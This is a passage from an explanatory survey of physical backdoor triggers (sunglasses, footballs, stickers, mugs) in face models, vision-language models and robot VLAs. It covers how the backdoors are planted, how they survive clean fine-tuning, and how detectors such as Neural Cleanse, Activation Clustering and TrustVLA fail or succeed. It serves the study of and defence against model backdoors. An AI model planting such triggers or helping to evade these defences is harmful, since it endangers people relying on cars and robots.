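Wenger and colleagues ran four defences using the original developers' code. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, appear in earlier sections. The other two filter training data by examining the model's internal activity for each example. Activation Clustering groups the examples by which neurons they activate and looks for a group that seems poisoned. Spectral Signatures uses SVD to find examples whose activity is unusual.

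The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged. For the other methods, it shows the average share of poisoned or triggered images that each one caught.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
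| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

**Activation Clustering** could easily have increased the poisoned share of the training data. It missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Typical values from these results are 46% of poisoned images caught and 66% of clean ones flagged. At those rates, filtering a training set of 1,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, would delete 115 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. That would leave 135 poisoned and 255 clean images, raising the poisoned share from 25% to about 35%.

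The method depends on triggered images activating different neurons from clean images. In these models, the correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the object and the layer. Wenger and colleagues believe the activations are similar because clean images already contain similar objects, so the model has ordinary features for them, which it wouldn't have for a block of random pixels. That seems plausible, and it should apply even more to a VLM, whose image encoder was trained on a much wider range of images.

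However, the paper gives no correlation for a pixel trigger for comparison. The correlations also don't predict the filter's results very well. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation in both layers, so they should have been the easiest trigger to find, but the filter caught only 47% of them.

**Spectral Signatures** relies on much the same assumption and caught 41% to 45% of the poisoned images. After the researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained the models, attack success fell by less than 2%. A small drop is expected, because even a filter that removed 43% of the poisoned images and no clean ones would only lower the poisoned share from 25% to 16%, which is still within the 15% to 25% the attack needs.

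**STRIP** relies on a trigger remaining visible when the defender blends the image with others. A bright square usually does, but a thin tattoo on a face fades into the blend, and the model's predictions then vary as they would for a clean image. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean images, STRIP caught only 11% of the images with the outline tattoo, not much better than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

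**Neural Cleanse** flagged 10 of the 60 backdoored models, assuming one model for each combination of six objects and ten target people. The paper doesn't explain in detail why it missed the rest. Large triggers are hard for the method to find, but size can't be the only problem, because the tattoos were small and it flagged none of the models that used them. Perhaps one fixed mask can't follow a tattoo as the face turns. However, the dots also moved with the face, and the method flagged 60% of the models that used them, so it isn't clear why the dots were easier to detect. Neural Cleanse also did poorly against the sunglasses and facial expressions described earlier, so its failure wasn't limited to one set of photographs.

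These results don't show how much of the failure is due to the triggers being physical. The published comparison doesn't include a pixel trigger in the same face models, so the small dataset or the high poisoning rate may have contributed. It also doesn't show how newer defences would perform. BYE and CleanSight, like Activation Clustering, rely on triggered images producing unusual activity inside the model. But they measure attention, and a trigger could still attract attention while leaving the neurons' overall activity looking normal, so they are worth testing on real objects.

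### Can an edited-in object stand in for a real one?

Photographing volunteers takes a long time, so researchers would like to edit objects into photos instead. Wenger and colleagues trained models on pictures with edited-in sunglasses and bandanas, then tested them on people wearing real ones. The real objects triggered the backdoors about as often as the edited ones did, at poisoning rates of up to 40%.

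The backdoors that Ni and colleagues planted also responded to real objects, but sometimes at quite different rates. The editing methods may explain why the two papers disagree. For the face models, the researchers photographed the sunglasses against a blank background and pasted that picture onto people's faces, where there is only one sensible place and size for it. For the driving models, an image generator drew a new football or cone into each street scene. A real football can be at almost any distance and may not look much like a generated one.

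Edited-in objects therefore seem good enough for planting a backdoor in a test model. They are riskier for testing a defence, because editing can leave traces such as a hard edge around the sunglasses. A detector might score well by learning to recognise that edge, then miss real sunglasses. Neither paper compares a defence's results on edited and real versions of the same trigger, which would take fairly little work for anyone who already had the photographs.

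### Objects that look like the trigger

Physical triggers are more likely than most pixel triggers to resemble other objects, which can then activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed people with 26 everyday accessories, including scarves, masks and headbands. In models with a bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories activated it over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were especially likely to do so. Anyone who tested such a model on people in hats would soon notice that it identified many of them as the same person.

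The sunglasses backdoor was harder to activate by accident. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. The researchers traced this to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which had taught the models that glasses alone don't indicate the target person. When they removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

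This is a problem for a defender who hopes to weaken a backdoor with varied clean data. Clean examples containing the trigger object itself should weaken the planted rule, as the cone example in the previous section suggested, but clean examples containing similar objects may only make the rule more precise. A driving dataset with many blue and yellow balloons could leave a backdoor that responds only to red ones, which testers would be less likely to discover by chance.

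An attacker can add such examples deliberately. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas to the training data, false activation fell considerably, though not to zero.

### A football and 3,000 clean images

There are only scattered results for VLMs. One is Yuan and colleagues' test of JPEG compression, described earlier. Ni and colleagues tried to repair LLaVA-1.5 models backdoored with a football trigger by training them further on clean street scenes from nuScenes, this time from the cars' rear cameras.

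They repeated the test with 600, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 and 3,000 clean examples, for both sudden braking and sudden acceleration. Attack success generally fell as the number of examples grew, and 3,000 examples could reduce it to 0%. Clean fine-tuning was far less effective against many of the pixel triggers in the previous section, where attack success often stayed above 90%.

One possible reason is that those repairs trained only the projector, mostly on captions, whereas LLaVA-1.5's language model was also unfrozen in the football attack and probably in its repair. The clean examples may also have used the same driving question as the poisoned ones. If so, training on them could have made the planted advice less likely in general, without teaching the model anything about footballs.

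The simple braking model from the previous section can show how this might happen. It needs one more term, c, for how ready the model is to say "brake" in any scene:

score = a · h + b · t + c

Suppose the model brakes when the score is above 3, there is no real hazard (h = 0), and b is 4. If c is 0, a football gives a score of 4 and the model brakes. If clean training lowers c to −2, the score is only 2 and the attack fails. But b hasn't changed, so the rule about footballs is still in the model, and later training that raised c could bring the attack back. The paper doesn't test whether this happens.

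It also leaves out two results that a defender would need: whether the researchers measured success on edited-in footballs or on their 25 photographs of real ones, and how well the model drives or answers ordinary questions after the repair. Performance after the repair matters because a model that responded to every scene with "continue at the same speed" would also have an attack success rate of 0%. The choice of rear-camera images adds to this concern, because advice that suits the view behind a car may not suit the view ahead.

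Ni and colleagues argue that the repair takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean VLM, which they consider infeasible for car companies that rely on models from third parties. But the repair used 3,000 examples, half as many as the attack, which trained on 3,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean ones. A car that saved one image a second would collect 3,000 in 50 minutes. If a person took a minute to write the correct advice for each, the set would take 50 hours, which is surely feasible for a car company.

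A better objection, which also applies to PSR, is that a company with 3,000 reliable examples and a trusted base model could fine-tune its own model.

### What 25 photographs can show

If the 0% result came from the 25 photographs of real footballs, it would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that the attack still works on a share p of all such photographs. The probability that it fails on all 25 is

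(1 − p)²⁵

A defender who sees no successes in 25 photographs can say with 95% confidence only that the trigger's true success rate is below about 11%, because a trigger that worked 11.3% of the time would still fail in all 25 about 5% of the time. At a rate just under 11%, a car would react to roughly one football in nine.

The same calculation gives these limits for larger tests:

| Photographs, with no successful attacks | Highest plausible attack success rate |
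|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the researchers instead used their 1,000 edited test images, the limit would be 0.3%, but would apply only to footballs edited into images. The table also assumes that the photographs are independent. We would learn much less from 25 pictures of one ball in one car park than from 25 pictures of different balls in different streets.

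Small tests are even worse at detecting a partial improvement. Before any repair, the football attack worked on 23 of the 25 real photographs (92%). If it worked on only 18 after a defence was applied, the drop of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. When 41 successes are split at random between two groups of 25, a gap at least this large occurs about 14% of the time.

### Stickers on fruit

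In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a physical trigger and nineteen defences, but they did not test the defences against the physical trigger. Their attack targets CLIP and similar models rather than VLMs that write answers. The trigger is a small pattern resembling a QR code that makes the model label an image "banana". The main tests used an older type of image encoder than LLaVA's. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs, or 0.3%.

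For the physical test, they printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on fruit, vegetables, dishes and packaging. They photographed these with two phones, varying the light, angle and distance, and some of the stickers were bent or partly covered. These are the attack success rates without any defence:

| Attack | Pattern in the image file | Photograph of a sticker |
|---|---|---|
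| BadNets | 97.00% | 17.86% |
| TrojVQA | 98.25% | 16.00% |
| VL-Trojan | 2.69% | 0% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.03% |

This gap is much bigger than the one between edited-in and real footballs or sunglasses. BadCLIP's trigger worked almost every time when it was edited into the image file, but never on a sticker. A printed code has to keep its fine detail to be recognisable, whereas a football is still recognisable when slightly blurred.

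The paper doesn't give the number of photographs. If 65.03% is a simple share of them, there were at least 143, the smallest number that gives that percentage. The figures for BadNets and TrojVQA could come from as few as 28 and 25 photographs, so the attacks may have had test sets of very different sizes.

Eight of the nineteen defences try to produce a clean model. Four of these train the finished model further on clean data, and the other four change the original training. The table gives attack success after each of the eight, for BadCLIP++ and the older BadCLIP. It also gives the BadCLIP++ model's clean accuracy on ImageNet, which was 58.92% without a defence.

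| Defence | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.50% | 99.99% | 54.12% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60% | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.61% | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| TSC | 96.57% | 99.99% | 55.51% |
| ABL, during training | 99.68% | 99.91% | 45.62% |
| UBT, during training | 0.02% | 98.67% | 57.20% |
| RoCLIP, during training | 90.13% | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| SafeCLIP, during training | 0.12% | 0.37% | 15.21% |

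The attack is very hard to remove, although the paper's summary is inaccurate in stating that attack success stays above 99.90% under all nineteen defences. The table supports that figure for only four of the eight. Three others left attack success at 96% or more, while SafeCLIP stopped the attack almost completely but produced a practically useless model.

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* questions how far to trust such comparisons. It points out that some published defences seem to stop BadCLIP while others barely affect it, and attributes this to differences in data and prompts. It claims that most reported improvements disappear under identical conditions, but gives no figures. Liang and colleagues compared the defences against BadCLIP on the same model, and the results still ranged from 0.02% to 99.68%, so the choice of defence seems to matter a great deal. However, Siyuan Liang, the first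 author of that comparison, also worked on CleanerCLIP and UBT, the two defences that stopped BadCLIP without ruining the model.

The remaining eleven defences are detectors. Three examine whole models. They flagged 10%, 30% and 20% of models backdoored with BadCLIP++, and 0%, 10% and 10% of clean models, so they were of little use. Three more filter the training data. One of these, VDC, looks for images that don't match their captions. It caught 58.21% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 29.43% of the clean ones. At those rates, cleaning the full training set would remove about 147,000 clean pairs and leave 627 poisoned ones.

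The last five detectors screen images at run time. The paper scores them by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing would give about 30% in this test. The results are hard to interpret because the paper states that a lower score means better detection, when normally a higher one does. If lower were better, BadCLIP++ would be the easiest to detect of the six attacks compared, yet the paper concludes that it is the hardest. If higher is better, the detectors' scores of 17% to 30% against BadCLIP++ are no better than guessing, which fits the paper's conclusion.

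All of these defence results come from patterns in image files. Liang and colleagues report no defence results for the stickers, so it is unclear how well the defences would work against them. The stickers activate the backdoor less reliably than the original pattern, so a repair that only weakens the backdoor might be enough to stop them. CleanerCLIP, which left the digital attack at 96.32%, could do considerably better against a bent sticker in poor light. A run-time detector might do worse if it has learned to recognise the sharp digital pattern.

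This test should compare the defended model's attack success rate with the 65.03% measured on stickers, not the 99.99% measured on image files. If the defence reduced attack success on the stickers to 50%, it would account for 15 percentage points of the drop from 99.99%. Printing and photographing the trigger would account for the other 35.

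## Can a robot's model detect and remove a physical trigger?

In the tests with footballs and stickers, a model received one photograph and gave one answer. A robot's model receives new images throughout a task, so a real object near the robot can trigger the backdoor repeatedly.

### How one wrong movement leads to more

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM fine-tuned to output robot actions. OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, controls a robot arm in a loop:

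1. The camera records the scene.
2. The model receives the image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate".
3. The model outputs an action made up of seven numbers. Three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.
4. The arm carries out the action, and the loop starts again.

A task can take hundreds of steps. If a backdoor shifts every movement 1 mm to the left, the gripper is 10 cm off course after 100 steps. A clean model can usually correct a small error because the next image shows where the gripper has ended up, but the backdoored model repeats the error while the trigger is in view. The arm may also reach positions that never appeared in the training data, where even a clean model might do badly.

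*BadVLA* (2025) found this kind of drift in simulated robots. With the trigger present, the arm started normally, gradually left its usual path and then failed to grasp the object. A monitor that detects only sudden, violent movements could miss this.

### Mugs that make a robot fail

The BadVLA attack used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. The tests on OpenVLA took place in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of household tasks, so all three triggers were computer-generated. Average attack success was 98.3% with the pixel block, 97.8% with the mug and 96.1% with the stick. When the mug was absent, the model with the mug backdoor still completed 95% to 100% of its tasks.

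Attack success has a different meaning here than for a model that writes text. The robot doesn't have to carry out a particular harmful action, because any failure counts. The formula is

ASR = (1 − s′ / c′) · (s / c)

Here s′ and s are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and c′ and c are the same rates for an unmodified model. The result can't exceed 100%.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested a physical trigger on a real robot. Their attack, INFUSE, puts a backdoor in a base model before users download it and fine-tune it on clean data. The trigger in their main example is a blue mug. After clean fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate was 95.3% for OpenVLA in LIBERO and 79.8% on a real Franka arm.

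The result for the real arm needs some context, because the robot often failed anyway:

| Task | Unmodified model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

The unmodified model knocked the object over 45% of the time with the trigger present, so the attack success rate on that task is (1 − 8/45) · (44/46), or 78.6%. The highest attack success rate, 88.9%, comes from a drop in task success from 18% to 2%. The mug clearly affected the robot, but someone who saw it fail once to put an object in a box would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

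A backdoor can also be outside the robot's main models. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in which a language model plans the task, a VLM finds the objects and a third component moves the arm. The attack, TrojanRobot, adds a malicious module that changes the text passed to the VLM when a trigger object is in the scene. The robot may then pick up the wrong object, even though its own VLM is clean. Wang and colleagues tested 18 tasks in simulators and on two real arms, a UR3e and a myCobot 280-Pi. They also tested six defences and describe the attack as robust.

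Inspecting the VLM's weights wouldn't expose TrojanRobot. The operator could instead log the text that leaves the planner and compare it with the text that reaches the VLM. If the planner's output names the bowl but the VLM's input names the knife, something between them has changed the text. This check would work whatever the trigger object was, provided the supplier of the malicious module didn't also control the logs.

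### What the simpler defences do

JPEG compression and added noise barely affected the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks in LIBERO. *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 97.7% with strong compression and 94.1% with strong noise. For INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues report 87.5% with strong compression and 91.5% with strong noise.

Evidence is mixed on whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 90.6% to 97.9% after the model was fine-tuned on new tasks. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data, attack success was 31.7%. They argue that BadVLA assumes the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, which could explain the difference. INFUSE doesn't need that influence because it plants its backdoor in parts of the model that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes.

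Weight-difference auditing tries to undo the suspicious part of the training. It compares each module of the suspect model with a clean base model, ranks the modules by how much their weights differ, and resets the most changed ones, usually 20% of them, to their base weights. Suppose a model has five modules with average weight changes of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Auditing would reset only the first, so a backdoor in the fourth would survive.

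INFUSE is a hard case for this method because legitimate changes from fine-tuning could rank above the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the image encoder, projector and language model 100 to 1,000 times less than the components that produce actions. The method also needs a clean base model, which a user who downloaded a poisoned one may not have.

Zhou and colleagues found that auditing left INFUSE's attack success at 90.4%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average of 60.1% after auditing, ranging from 20.9% to 98.9% across the four sets of tasks, so an operator who tested auditing on only one set could be badly misled. Fu and colleagues also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network, but it ruined the INFUSE model, which failed all 500 attempts without the trigger on one set of tasks.

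### Following one frame through TrustVLA

Fu and colleagues' own defence, TrustVLA, tries to remove the trigger from the camera image without changing the model's weights. The operator needs access to the model's internal values and a small set of clean runs, but no examples of the trigger.

Suppose that a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and a blue mug at the edge of the table is the trigger. OpenVLA turns the camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 visual tokens. At every layer, TrustVLA compares each token's internal vector h with the language model's output vector w for each entry k in the vocabulary. This is the same translation into words as the logit lens described earlier. TrustVLA then computes the "evidence" for each entry and adds it up:

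E = Σ exp(wₖ · h)

It converts the total into an uncertainty score:

u = V / (E + 2V)

V is the size of the vocabulary. More evidence means less uncertainty. Fu and colleagues treat u as an internal measurement to compare with clean runs, not as the probability that the model is wrong.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a trigger adds a similar amount of evidence to many visual tokens at once. With a vocabulary of only four entries, three tokens with evidence of 2, 12 and 32 would have uncertainties of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If a trigger added 200 to the evidence for each token, the uncertainties would fall to about 0.019, 0.018 and 0.017. The differences in uncertainty between parts of the scene would almost disappear. Fu and colleagues found this pattern in both BadVLA and INFUSE models.

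TrustVLA combines these measurements into one risk score for the frame. For OpenVLA it uses five statistics: the mean uncertainty, the minimum uncertainty, the highest evidence in any layer, the evidence in the late layers, and the spread of uncertainty across the image in the first layer. Like CleanSight, the run-time defence described earlier, it divides each statistic's distance from its normal value by its usual spread, then adds the results, counting changes in the suspicious direction as positive. If mean uncertainty is normally 0.20 with a spread of 0.02, a value of 0.15 adds 2.5 to the score. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the scores from clean frames plus a safety margin.

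The main symptom Fu and colleagues emphasise is how even the uncertainty is in the later layers, but none of the five statistics measures this directly. A low mean and minimum presumably serve as proxies. An unfamiliar but harmless scene could also lower them, so the variety of the clean runs matters.

In the example, let the threshold be 5 and the frame's score 12. TrustVLA raises an alarm and looks for the cause. For every visual token j, it computes

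promotion = attention in the later layers / average attention in all layers

A token over the bowl might receive 2% of the attention both in the later layers and on average, for a ratio of 1. A token over the mug might receive 0.6% in the later layers and 0.2% on average, for a ratio of 3. The mug token gets less attention than the bowl token, but its share rises in the later layers. TrustVLA takes the eight tokens with the highest ratios and builds small candidate regions around them. Each region can cover at most 16 tokens, about 6% of the image.

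It then masks each region temporarily and computes the risk score again. These are invented results for the example frame:

| Masked region | Size in tokens | New risk score | Below the threshold of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 9 | 11.5 | No |
| Mug | 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Mug and part of the plate | 14 | 2.8 | Yes |

Masking the bowl barely changes the score, so TrustVLA rejects that region. Masking the mug brings the score back to normal. Masking the larger region lowers the score slightly more but also removes part of the plate, so TrustVLA selects only the mug.

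Finally, software fills in the mug's region to match the table around it, a process called inpainting. The model then uses the edited image to choose the arm's next action. If no small region brings the score below the threshold, TrustVLA reports a fault and stops the robot.

TrustVLA differs from CleanSight mainly in its masking test, since CleanSight uses attention to choose the tokens it blocks. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed Bera, a robot defence that masks areas with unusual attention and reconstructs the image. Attention alone seems less reliable. In a separate test with BadVLA, the robot completed 74.0% of its tasks with the trigger present when regions were chosen by attention alone, compared with 88.4% under the full TrustVLA method.

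### How well TrustVLA works in simulation

Fu and colleagues ran 500 attempts with the trigger and 500 without it for each set of LIBERO tasks. They measured attack success as the relative drop in the robot's success rate when the trigger was present. For example, the defended BadVLA model completed 92.8% of the longest tasks without the trigger and 84.0% with it, so attack success was (92.8 − 84.0) / 92.8, or 9.5%.

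| Defence | Average attack success, BadVLA | Average attack success, INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 100% |
| Added noise | 100% | 100% |
| Weight-difference auditing | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Across the four sets of tasks, attack success with TrustVLA ranged from 0.6% to 9.5% for BadVLA and from 0% to 6.3% for INFUSE. The robot's success without the trigger hardly changed. Attack success with TrustVLA was also 9% or less when Fu and colleagues varied the size, position and appearance of the BadVLA trigger.

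Locating a trigger seems harder than detecting that one is present. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs. When Fu and colleagues gave the software the BadVLA trigger's exact location, the robot completed 96.1% of its tasks with the trigger present, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA had to locate it. In a smaller test on the longest tasks, the failures were concentrated in two cluttered scenes.

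TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.15% in the same simulator, though this might not hold elsewhere. Fu and colleagues also covered part of the image with a harmless white or grey patch, and TrustVLA raised no alarms in 20 runs with each colour. They report no similar test with an unfamiliar but harmless object, such as a new mug, which would matter more for a robot in a kitchen.

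The false alarm rate also depends on how many clean examples the operator uses to calibrate the system. In a separate test on stored measurements from both attacks, the rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results for whole runs, but calibrating with only a handful of examples would be unwise.

The VLA took about 103 to 114 milliseconds to choose its actions. TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds per call in clean runs and 16 to 50 in triggered ones. These averages hide a longer pause, because TrustVLA searched for a region in only 3% to 8% of the calls in triggered runs. In one case, the average rose from 20.8 to 50.3 milliseconds while the software searched in 7.4% of calls. Each search would therefore take about

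(50.3 − 20.8) / 0.074 ≈ 400 milliseconds

That may be acceptable for an arm stacking blocks, but not for a fast machine near people. The longest tasks had the lowest share of calls with a search, which would fit the software searching once per run and then reusing the region. If so, a physical trigger could be a problem for a wrist-mounted camera, because the trigger moves across the image whenever the arm moves.

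Fu and colleagues also trained BadVLA to make its internal measurements look normal. TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs, and attack success was 6.3% in one version and 0% in the other. This result is encouraging, but it covers one set of tasks and one method of evasion, chosen by the team that designed the defence.

### A purple block in front of a real arm

The physical test used a different VLA, π0.5, which produces smooth sequences of movements instead of OpenVLA's action tokens. In simulation, TrustVLA had reduced BadVLA's attack success on π0.5 from nearly 100% to between 0.4% and 24.1%. TrustVLA was again weakest on the longest tasks, where the robot succeeded 60.6% of the time with the trigger present.

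For the real test, Fu and colleagues placed a purple wooden block in the workspace of an arm with two cameras. The robot had to put imitation strawberries in a bowl, or put an orange block on a plate and stack a red one on top. These are the successful runs out of 30:

| Model and condition | Strawberries | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 26 | 30 |
| BadVLA, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| BadVLA, purple block present | 1 | 1 |
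| BadVLA with TrustVLA, purple block present | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA clearly helped in both tasks, reducing attack success by the paper's measure to 11.8% for the strawberries and 14.3% for the blocks. These percentages make the robot's performance look better than it was, because the backdoored model was already poor at the strawberry task. It succeeded in 17 runs without the trigger, compared with 26 for the clean model, so ordinary testing without the purple block might have revealed a problem.

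For 15 successes in 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 33% to 67%. For 24 successes, it is 63% to 90%. Fu and colleagues also don't report how the defended arm performed without the purple block, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Which triggers were real?

Fu and colleagues say TrustVLA is meant to handle a range of triggers, including physical objects, but most of the evidence comes from simulation. A simulated mug doesn't fit neatly into the four levels of realism described earlier, because the robot acts on it over many frames, as it would on a real object, but no real camera has recorded it.

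| Test | Trigger | Defence tested? |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA in LIBERO, main trigger | Pixel block | Yes, compression, noise and fine-tuning |
| BadVLA in LIBERO, other triggers | Simulated mug and stick | None reported |
| INFUSE in LIBERO | Simulated mug | Yes, compression, noise and auditing |
| INFUSE on a Franka arm | Real mug | Only clean fine-tuning |
| TrustVLA against BadVLA in LIBERO | Apparently a patch | Yes |
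| TrustVLA against INFUSE in LIBERO | Presumably a simulated mug | Yes |
| TrustVLA on a real arm | Real purple block | Yes |

The two uncertain entries are inferences. Fu and colleagues describe a "patched" region in a BadVLA example, and they followed the published INFUSE procedure but don't name the INFUSE trigger. The 7.0% average for BadVLA is therefore not clear evidence about physical objects. The real-object evidence for TrustVLA comes from 60 defended runs with one purple block.

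### When the robot needs the trigger object

TrustVLA removes the purple block from the image, but the block is still on the table. As with a deleted traffic cone, the model can no longer avoid it, so the arm could hit it on the way to the strawberries. A separate collision sensor that used the original image, or no image at all, could reduce this risk.

The problem is worse when the task requires the trigger. Suppose the instruction is "put the blue mug in the box" and the trigger is the blue mug. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that can't be separated from an object the task needs. They say TrustVLA should detect such a trigger and stop the robot instead of trying to recover.

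TrustVLA may erase the mug that the model has to pick up. Its rule checks only the size of a region and the risk score after that region is masked. The mug is small, and masking it would probably bring the score back to normal, so TrustVLA would accept the region and erase the mug. The fail-safe would not prevent this, because it applies only when no region passes the test. The model would then have to pick up an object that was missing from its image.

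Before erasing the suspect region, the robot could check whether it contains an object named in the instruction. For example, a separate, trusted model could locate "the blue mug", and the robot could stop if that location overlapped with the region. This check would miss necessary objects that the instruction doesn't name, as in "clear the table".

This case is plausible because Zhou and colleagues, in their tests on the real arm, used everyday objects such as cups, bottles and boxes both as things to manipulate and as triggers.

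### When there is no single region to remove

Newer attacks test TrustVLA's assumption that a trigger occupies one small, visible region. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an upside-down cup as one of its triggers. In simulation, the attack was highly effective when the cup was upside down, but succeeded only about 10% of the time when it was upright or on its side. Masking the cup might still work, unless the robot needs to see the cup to turn it over.

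Their other triggers are part of the background, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a plaid shirt. A distant plant could fit within TrustVLA's limit of 6% of the image, but someone standing close to the camera probably wouldn't. In that case, TrustVLA should stop the robot if it detects the trigger at all. Nobody has published a test of TrustVLA against FlowHijack.

The defences that An and colleagues did test don't need to find a region, but they worked only partly. One rejects any movement that ends more than 10 cm from the target. It reduced attack success from 100% to 17.8% when the backdoor forced the arm into a fixed pose, but only to 82.2% when the backdoor pushed the arm slightly off course. Another defence, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, left attack success at 67.7% on one set of tasks and 55.6% on another.

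Some triggers aren't in the image. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the starting position of the robot's arm. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, combine a change to the arm's position reading with a special token in the instruction. This worked 66% to 67% of the time on SmolVLA, a small VLA. Another of their attacks adds a noise pattern across every camera frame, so inpainting a small region can't remove it either.

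TrustVLA's risk score might still react to these triggers, but TrustVLA could then at best stop the robot. Stopping is much safer than letting the arm carry on, but the task still fails, and BadVLA and INFUSE count task failure as a successful attack.

The position trigger in Syeda and Elmahallawy's tests was also an altered reading rather than a real pose. They gave the model the same reading at every step, wherever the arm really was. Their demonstration on a real arm followed a script and didn't use a backdoored model. An operator could expose an altered reading by comparing it with a second position sensor, but this wouldn't help if the backdoor responded to a pose the arm had really taken.
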